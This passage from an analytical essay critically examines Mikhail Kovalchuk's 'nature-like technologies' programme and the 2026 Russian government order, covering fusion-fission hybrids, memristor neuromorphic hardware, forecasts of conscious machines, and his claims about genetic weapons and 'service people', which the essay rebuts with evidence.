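**3D printing.** Kovalchuk's claim that additive manufacturing uses nature's own method is only loosely true. Organisms grow by assembling molecules in water at mild temperatures, whereas a metal printer melts powder with a laser. They are alike only in that both add material, as bricklaying also does. Printing living tissue, which the order includes, is a stronger example. But under the same heading, the order also lists polyaryletherketones, a family of plastics that engineers value because they are very hard to break down.

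Kovalchuk's choice of fusion as the key nature-like technology shows how much the missing word "living" matters. According to Kashevarova's second report, *Mikhail Kovalchuk Named the Key Nature-like Technology* (2026), he chose it because fusion "is what happens in stars". Stars are not alive, so fusion fails the 2019 definition. It meets the order's principle about natural functions, but so does an ordinary fission reactor, since uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago, and so does a coal fire. Only the requirement about the resource cycle could exclude the coal fire, and nobody has said how to measure that.

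Fusion engineers copy stars only loosely. The Sun's gravity holds ordinary hydrogen together while it fuses so slowly that the core produces less heat per cubic metre than a human body. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber, magnets confine deuterium and tritium, two heavier forms of hydrogen, at more than 100 million degrees. Tritium is so rare in nature that operators would have to make it from lithium. It is at least as reasonable to call a solar panel nature-like, since it runs on the Sun's own fusion.

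### The fusion-fission hybrid

Kovalchuk conceded to Kashevarova that the arrival of fusion power keeps moving further into the future. As an intermediate step, he proposed using neutrons from a fusion device to turn thorium or natural uranium into fuel for ordinary reactors. A thorium-232 nucleus that absorbs a neutron decays in two steps into uranium-233, which can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239 in a similar way.

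*Development and Integration Study of Fusion-Fission Hybrid Systems into Nuclear Power Fuel Cycle*, by Shpanskiy and Kuteev, describes the Kurchatov design, DEMO-FNS, as it stood around 2021. A tokamak produces 40 megawatts of fusion power, and a surrounding layer of nuclear material produces 400 megawatts by fission. The fission power is ten times greater because one fission releases about 11 times as much energy as one fusion reaction, and each fusion neutron leads to a little under one fission on average. The layer is subcritical, meaning each generation of neutrons produces only about 0.94 times as many in the next, so the chain reaction dies out when the tokamak stops. Heating the plasma takes 36 megawatts, nearly as much as fusion releases, so the device makes sense as a neutron source but not as a fusion power station.

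The design could breed fuel, but it is mainly meant to destroy minor actinides, the long-lived elements such as americium that build up in spent fuel. It would convert 906 kilograms of a 26-tonne load in one irradiation. Shpanskiy and Kuteev planned the first facility for 2033, a pilot plant for 2045 and an industrial plant for 2055. They calculated that three or four industrial plants could destroy these elements as fast as Russia's reactors produced them.

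All this may be useful, but it is hard to say what the whole device copies in nature. Stars fuse hydrogen and the Oklo deposits split uranium, but nothing in nature uses one reaction to drive the other, and no organism handles americium. The hybrid is closer to a circular economy for nuclear waste.

The order comes closest to a measurable standard on nuclear energy. It bases "nature-like nuclear energy" on radiation-equivalent burial, which in Russian nuclear engineering means that the waste put into the ground should be no more hazardous than the uranium taken out of it. Engineers can calculate both hazards. The government could have set similar tests for carbon, metals or water, but did not.

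### What the state programme consists of

The plan for 2026–2028 has nine measures. Three concern research. The Kurchatov Institute and other bodies are to draw up a research plan in 2026, carry it out by the end of 2027, and in 2027 prepare a second plan that depends on additional money. In 2026 the science ministry is to organise access to scientific facilities. The other five measures cover degree courses, school programmes, teacher training, internships and an international forum. The Kurchatov Institute is responsible, alone or with others, for every measure except the ministry's.

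An appendix lists 13 research topics, including the living cell, the brain, farming, medicines and nuclear medicine. It describes the expected results without numbers, as technologies "developed" or approaches "formed", for example. Some of these results don't clearly fit the definition. The order lists fuel cells that run on natural gas and other hydrocarbons under energy generation "built into the natural resource cycle". The topic on social sciences and the humanities includes materials for restoring cultural heritage.

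The new plan may lack targets because of experience with an earlier Russian programme, since nobody can show that a plan without targets has missed them. Gaeva and Vasilov recall that the earlier programme aimed to raise domestic biotechnology output 33-fold by 2020, and that biotechnology still made up less than 0.5 percent of the economy at the end of 2017.

The order lists funding sources but not amounts. All 13 topics draw on the Kurchatov Institute's programme for 2023–2027, which the government approved in February 2023, nine months before Putin asked for a plan on nature-like technologies. This suggests that much of the research was already under way or planned under other names.

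Nine of the 14 infrastructure items are large physics facilities: five synchrotron light sources, a neutron source, a proton accelerator and two tokamaks. The total is ten if a centre for superconductors in fusion reactors is counted. The other four are an international association of research organisations, a nuclear medicine centre, a test centre for marine technology and a certification centre for 3D printing. None of the 14 is devoted to ecology or industrial biotechnology.

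The government also counts more than 350 scientific and educational organisations, 150 engineering organisations and 200 industrial enterprises as equipped for work in the field, and calls Russia one of the field's leaders. It made this count before any criteria existed and does not explain how. A paragraph later it admits that research "remains fragmentary" and is scattered across different subjects.

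### The dispute over the term

Agafonov quotes I. I. Kontorovich, who wrote in 2023 that the concept had no generally accepted scientific interpretation. Kontorovich wrote that some people see it as the technological basis of Russia's future economy, others see it as a "marketing ploy" to obtain funding, and others deny that any technology deserves the name. He did not endorse the suspicion about funding, and he offered his own list of features. Agafonov agrees that no common understanding exists but supports the transition to these technologies.

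The competing definitions support Kontorovich's point. Polyakov (2024) collects several in *Nature-Like Technologies as an Innovative Feedback to the Challenges of the XXI Century*. One covers any technology based on existing knowledge of natural processes, which would include nearly all of engineering. Another is based on lower entropy, illustrated by ploughing methods that need fewer operations. Polyakov lists the lack of clear standards as one obstacle to adoption, and he himself classes metal casting with ice patterns as nature-like. Agafonov cites papers that apply the term to pasture farming in Dagestan and to a radiophysical treatment for disease.

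It is easier to show that the label can be applied loosely than that anyone chose it to win money. But the institute that promotes the concept would use many of the new machines, so it has an incentive to choose a label that attracts funding.

Kovalchuk and colleagues argued in 2019, before Kontorovich's article appeared, that one must see nature's building processes in motion before copying them. This is the closest thing to a Kurchatov reply to him. On this view, it is too early to expect a catalogue of finished technologies, because the synchrotrons have to come first. The argument is a fair defence of the light sources and the neutron source, but not of the tokamaks. People also developed fermentation and algae cultivation without first observing the processes in this way.

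It also addresses only imitation. A synchrotron can show how an enzyme moves, but not whether a factory built around that enzyme fits into the resource cycle. To find that out, somebody would have to add up the materials, energy and waste over the product's whole life, as environmental engineers already do in life-cycle assessment. The order makes a "metrological base" for nature-like technologies a priority, but in the 2019 article the core of that base is the synchrotrons and neutron sources themselves.

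## Synthetic biology and AI as tools and as threats

Engineers can use synchrotrons to study living processes but not to reproduce them. Kovalchuk relies on genetic technology and brain-like electronics for that. He considers both fields dangerous because people who can reproduce these processes can also interfere with them, including in other people.

### Genetic technology

Gene editing changes chosen sites in an existing organism's DNA. Kovalchuk and colleagues treat it as the basic means of copying living systems. Synthetic biology goes further by designing living systems with chosen properties, including ones not found in nature.

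The federal genetics programme they describe covers medicine, farming, industrial microbiology and biosafety. Russian laboratories were to develop more productive crops and livestock, and microbes that make all the most important biotechnology products. The programme was also meant to reduce Russia's "critical dependence" on foreign genetic databases, software and instruments. None of the aims they list concerns the resource cycle. A microbe that makes a useful chemical would serve the programme equally well whether it used straw, which might help to close the cycle, or imported sugar.

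Under the February 2026 order, researchers are to use synthetic biology and AI together to develop "approaches" to creating chimeric and competing organisms that fight pathogens. The order also contains a warning that nobody can foresee all the consequences if artificial living systems get into the environment, but its entry on chimeric and competing organisms includes no containment requirement.

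### How a memristor imitates a synapse

In April 2016 Kovalchuk told Vandenko that the first computer designers knew the brain was the better machine but could not build a biocomputer. They used silicon because it was simple. The repeating unit of a silicon crystal has eight atoms, while that of a protein crystal has hundreds of thousands. He believed scientists now understood living matter well enough to combine it with microelectronics. This account leaves out silicon's advantages. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can copy a program exactly from one chip to another.

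The Kurchatov Institute's main component for brain-like hardware is the memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Learning changes how strongly a synapse, the junction between two neurons, transmits signals. In a memristor, conductance represents that strength. A small voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, while a larger voltage changes the conductance, and the change persists for a time.

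The institute's devices use polyaniline, a plastic that conducts electricity well when partly oxidized and poorly when reduced. A voltage moves ions between a thin polyaniline film and an adjacent electrolyte, shifting the film towards one state or the other.

Engineers can arrange memristors in a grid, with inputs along the rows and outputs along the columns. The currents in each column add up, so the grid multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step. This operation makes up most of the computation in a neural network. An ordinary chip must fetch the weights from memory, and fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

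### What the Kurchatov group built

Kovalchuk and colleagues cite four papers on this work, dating from 2015 to 2018. In the first, Vyacheslav Demin, Victor Erokhin and others built a perceptron, a very simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the 1950s. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a perceptron computes

w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The memristors stored the weights. The researchers adjusted them after each wrong answer until the device had learned two logic functions: NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR, which gives 1 only when both are 0. Weights of 3, −2 and −2, for example, produce NAND.

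A single layer cannot learn XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. It would need w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂ to both be above zero, and w₀ and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ to both be zero or less. But the two pairs have the same sum, 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, which cannot be above zero and also zero or less. In 2016 the group solved XOR by adding a second layer. In 2018 they reported a smaller memristor that switched hundreds of times faster than their earlier ones and lasted at least 10,000 switching cycles.

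This is useful materials research, but Kovalchuk and colleagues cite it to support the claim that such systems are approaching the human brain in energy use and computing performance. A network with a handful of weights is very weak evidence for that, since the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses.

Other groups have built much larger systems. In 2023 IBM researchers ran speech recognition on chips that each held 35 million phase-change memory cells, which also store weights as conductance. Intel's Hala Point, a digital neuromorphic computer announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts, so Hala Point uses about 10,000 times as much power per neuron. Intel says it can run its neurons 20 times faster than the brain, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 500. However, its neurons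 are far simpler than biological ones.

In 2026 developers still train and run the largest AI models on conventional digital processors, such as those from Nvidia and Google. Memristors vary from one device to the next, and their conductance drifts. Converting signals between analogue and digital form also uses up part of the energy that memristors save. Neuromorphic chips are more promising for small tasks that must run constantly on little power, such as processing the signal from a sensor.

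The 2026 order includes grids of memristors with several conductance levels and "results" from developing a prototype neuromorphic processor. The government wants devices that approach the brain in capability and efficiency, but again sets no numerical targets.

### Machines with "elements of consciousness"

In the 2026 order, the government repeated the 2019 forecast of machines with "elements of consciousness" and the ability to acquire knowledge. It also still mentioned the transformation of human consciousness, though without the word "radical", and no longer mentioned communities of machines.

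Neither text contains an argument that the machines will be conscious. The forecast in the order begins with "thus", but consciousness does not follow from the preceding sentences, which state only that nanotechnology can produce new materials, that combining it with biotechnology can reproduce living matter, and that information technology can reproduce natural ways of processing information.

A defender of Kovalchuk's forecast could argue that the brain is a physical system, so a sufficiently faithful copy should have whatever consciousness the brain has. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what the copy would have to reproduce. Functionalists believe that the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness, in which case an ordinary computer could be conscious and memristors would be unnecessary. Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist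 Giulio Tononi proposed, tie consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware. On their view, a neuromorphic machine might be conscious even if an ordinary computer running the same program was not. Kovalchuk and his colleagues take no position on this question and offer no test for "elements of consciousness", though the forecast needs both.

The ability to acquire knowledge is easier to judge, and conventional AI systems already have a good deal of it. They learn from examples, write software and divide long tasks among several copies of a program. Their neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, but they run on chips that do not imitate neurons. Part of the forecast has therefore come true without the hardware that Kovalchuk considers necessary.

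### Biogenetic intervention

Kovalchuk and colleagues warn that the same technologies allow deliberate interference in human life and even in human evolution. They distinguish two forms of this interference, biogenetic and cognitive.

Their main biogenetic example is an artificial cell with only the genes it needs to live and reproduce. They write that, depending on what its makers add, the cell could be a highly effective medicine or part of a weapon of mass destruction that acts selectively on different "ethnogenetic groups".

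The idea of a minimal cell has a real basis. In 2016 a team led by the American geneticist Craig Venter reported a bacterium with only 473 genes. But the team had placed a synthetic genome in an existing cell, did not know what about a third of the genes did, and had to grow the bacterium in a rich laboratory medium. The bacterium was a research tool, far from either of the uses Kovalchuk describes.

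The claim about ethnic weapons is much weaker. Kovalchuk and colleagues support it by citing only two of their own earlier articles. Geneticists have known of a basic obstacle since 1972, when Richard Lewontin calculated that about 85 percent of human genetic variation lies within populations. Ethnic groups differ mainly in how common particular variants are, and very few variants occur in everyone in one group and nobody outside it. A weapon based on such differences would spare many of its intended victims and harm many other people, probably including the attacker's own citizens.

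Some biosecurity specialists have taken the idea seriously as a future risk. The British Medical Association warned in 1999 that advances in genetics might eventually make such weapons possible, and it returned to the subject in 2004. Nobody is publicly known to have made one, and specialists generally worry more about pathogens that would harm people of any origin.

Kovalchuk and colleagues also mention new sources of narcotics and "superweeds", wild plants that have acquired resistance to herbicides from genetically modified crops. Their source on superweeds is *Seeds of Destruction*, a book by the political writer F. William Engdahl. Canadian researchers have documented such a transfer from oilseed rape to a wild relative. But most resistant weeds evolved resistance on their own after farmers sprayed the same herbicide year after year, so superweeds are a poor illustration of what happens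 when artificial organisms escape.

### Cognitive intervention

The second danger is that somebody will control people's minds and bodies from outside. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that interfaces between brains and machines, or between two brains, could give a person a chosen picture of reality. They add that the internet already allows "fairly effective" control of individual and mass consciousness.

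The Kurchatov Institute develops such interfaces itself. The same article reports a prototype "eye–brain–computer" interface for prostheses, wheelchairs, drones and robots. A user selects an object by looking at it, and the system uses the brain's electrical activity to help tell a deliberate look from an accidental one. The device reads signals from the brain but does not send any to it.

Researchers have also sent signals into the brain, but with very limited results. In 2013 a University of Washington team used one person's brain activity to trigger a magnetic pulse over another person's head, which made that person's hand move. Implanted electrodes can ease tremor and sometimes alter mood. No existing device comes close to producing a detailed false picture of the world.

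Online influence is a more immediate danger, though most of the evidence shows effects too weak to call "control." In a 2012 experiment on nearly 690,000 Facebook users, researchers hid some of the positive posts in people's feeds. The share of positive words in those people's own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. A 2023 study of Russia's influence campaign on Twitter during the 2016 American election found no measurable change in the attitudes of users who had seen it. Conversations with AI may be more persuasive. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short exchange with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. People could use the same ability to spread false beliefs.

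Kovalchuk's programme makes this threat harder to define. He and his colleagues want to transform human consciousness by combining information and cognitive technologies with the social sciences and humanities, and they name the same combination as the means of cognitive attack. They do not explain who would decide what people's consciousness should become, or how anyone could distinguish this transformation from manipulation.

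### The speech about "service people"

The 2019 article refers readers to Kovalchuk's speech to the Federation Council on 30 September 2015 for a "detailed analysis" of these threats. He told the senators that elites had always tried to make everyone else serve them, first under slavery, then feudalism and capitalism. They had failed each time because the people they ruled were biologically the same as they were, became more aware of themselves and wanted to join the elite. He said technology had now made it possible to intervene in human evolution and remove this obstacle.

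According to the Radio Liberty report that Vechnaya Molodost reposted, Kovalchuk said the goal was to create "a fundamentally new subspecies of Homo sapiens", the "service person". Such people would have limited self-awareness and live on cheap genetically modified food, and others would control their reproduction. He added that nobody could prevent this any longer, because it was "the development of science". Within four years he was promoting a federal programme to edit the genes of crops.

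His examples implied that the United States was creating service people, though he did not say so directly. He quoted a 1974 American national security memorandum on population policy. The memorandum concerned population growth and family planning in developing countries, partly because American officials wanted secure supplies of minerals. It contained no plan to alter human biology. Kovalchuk also said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was working on mind control and "ethnogenetic systems". He said the names of its projects were enough to show the scale of the work, though a project's name is poor evidence of what its researchers can do.

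Kovalchuk also said in the speech that treating individual freedom as absolute destroyed sovereign states. He described childless families and LGBT values as ideas contrary to nature that somebody was introducing into mass consciousness. He then recalled the nuclear rivalry between the Soviet Union and the United States, warned against letting only one country possess a technology, and called for Russia to make convergent research a strategic priority.

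Grinbaum, the philosopher of science, had not heard the speech, but when Radio Liberty asked him whether these fields threatened Russia's security, he said the threat seemed to be political rhetoric of a kind that starts from real science and adds futuristic forecasts. The journalist Maria Antonova's *Putin's Great Patriotic Pseudoscience* (2016) called the speech an insane conspiracy theory that concealed a request for more state money for Kovalchuk's institute, according to a summary in Vechnaya Molodost's *"Bad science" under the wing of the authorities* (2016). The speech did end with a call for research of the kind his institute does, but wanting money for that research would not make his warning false.

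The biology is a better reason to reject it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness, and by the tenth generation 18 percent of the pups actively sought human contact. Foxes can breed at a year old, but ten human generations take about 250 years, and the breeders would have to control people's choice of partners throughout. Gene editing could in principle be faster. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, but he had tried to change only one gene. Nobody knows how to edit a person's self-awareness, and traits such as obedience depend on upbringing and on many genes, each with a small effect.

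Vandenko asked Kovalchuk about the speech's claims on ethnic weapons and human servants. Kovalchuk replied that intellect was the most valuable commodity and that a state could control world science by setting its goals from one centre and luring away the best researchers. "Service people" might therefore be a metaphor for scientists who unknowingly work for another country, though this reading does not explain the references to controlled reproduction and a new subspecies. When Vandenko asked why colleagues were sceptical, Kovalchuk said that people resist anything new, and recalled the protests over nanotechnology in 2007. He neither withdrew the claims nor gave evidence for them.

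Kovalchuk's account has since changed to include AI. *Top Russian Nuclear Scientist Claims West Plans to Kill 90% of Humanity* (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2025), an October 2025 article for a Ukrainian outlet, relays a report by the Russian outlet Agentstvo on a speech he gave to teachers. According to the article, Kovalchuk said that technology and robots were making human labour obsolete. He claimed that Western elites had therefore begun to reduce their populations, first by promoting LGBT identities and childlessness, and that they would kill the rest with a virus that had 90 percent mortality. He had made similar claims about depopulation in September 2024. In the 2025 speech he also linked AI, including ChatGPT, to a widening gap between rich and poor and to wars over energy, and he described dependence on digital tools as a "digital gulag".

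In 2015 Kovalchuk said the supposed plot was to create obedient workers, but by 2025 he said the plotters no longer needed most workers. Economists take seriously the possibility that automation will reduce the demand for labour and increase inequality, but Kovalchuk offered no evidence that this has led anyone to plan mass murder.

### Control during development

Kovalchuk and Naraikin made a more sober proposal in their 2016 article for *Security Index*. According to PIR Center's summary, *Mikhail Kovalchuk and Oleg Naraykin on the potential and threats* (2017), they argued that humanity had traditionally controlled the results of technology, as it does with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but that control of nature-like technologies would have to begin during development because controlling the results might come too late. The summary does not mention inspectors, licences or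 any other means of control during development.

The contrast with existing treaties is overstated. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, already bans developing biological weapons as well as possessing them. Its weakness is that it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium long before anyone could make a bomb from them. Early control works better for nuclear technology because the materials are scarce and the plants are large.

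Kovalchuk and his colleagues list three features of nature-like technologies that multiply the risk: civilian and military uses overlap, the technologies are cheap enough for people to make weapons in improvised conditions, and nobody can predict everything that artificial organisms will do outside the laboratory. They conclude from the overlap that existing controls are ineffective. For example, an inspector who finds a laboratory developing a medicine may not be able to tell whether its staff also intend to make a weapon.

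Early control could still work where developers depend on a few suppliers or facilities. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and orders, funders can review risky experiments before paying for them, and governments can monitor the large computing centres where companies train advanced AI. These measures would miss people who could do everything themselves. But if nature-like technologies depend on synchrotrons, as Kovalchuk and colleagues argue elsewhere in the article, much of the original research will happen at a few state facilities. Those facilities would be the obvious place to start applying controls, because cheap copying comes later.

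In Russia this would mean controlling the Kurchatov Institute, which leads the state plan and evaluates its scientific results. None of the plan's nine measures creates an independent safety review. The order includes research on the ethics of technology and on biosecurity, but the biosecurity research is mostly on detecting pathogens and developing vaccines, which help only once a dangerous organism exists.

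Early control also conflicts with Kovalchuk's call for speed. Reviewing experiments and waiting for other countries to agree on rules would slow research, but he warns that Russia would be in danger if another country got ahead. Similarly, directly after listing the risks in the order, the government states that national security depends on the state's ability to "stimulate and ensure" the creation and use of nature-like technologies.

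Speed and control would be compatible if rival states accepted the same limits and could verify each other's compliance. However, Kovalchuk and colleagues admire the Soviet atomic project as a precedent and credit it with decades of peace. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. Kovalchuk and Naraikin warned in 2016 against this order of events, in which controls come after the weapons.
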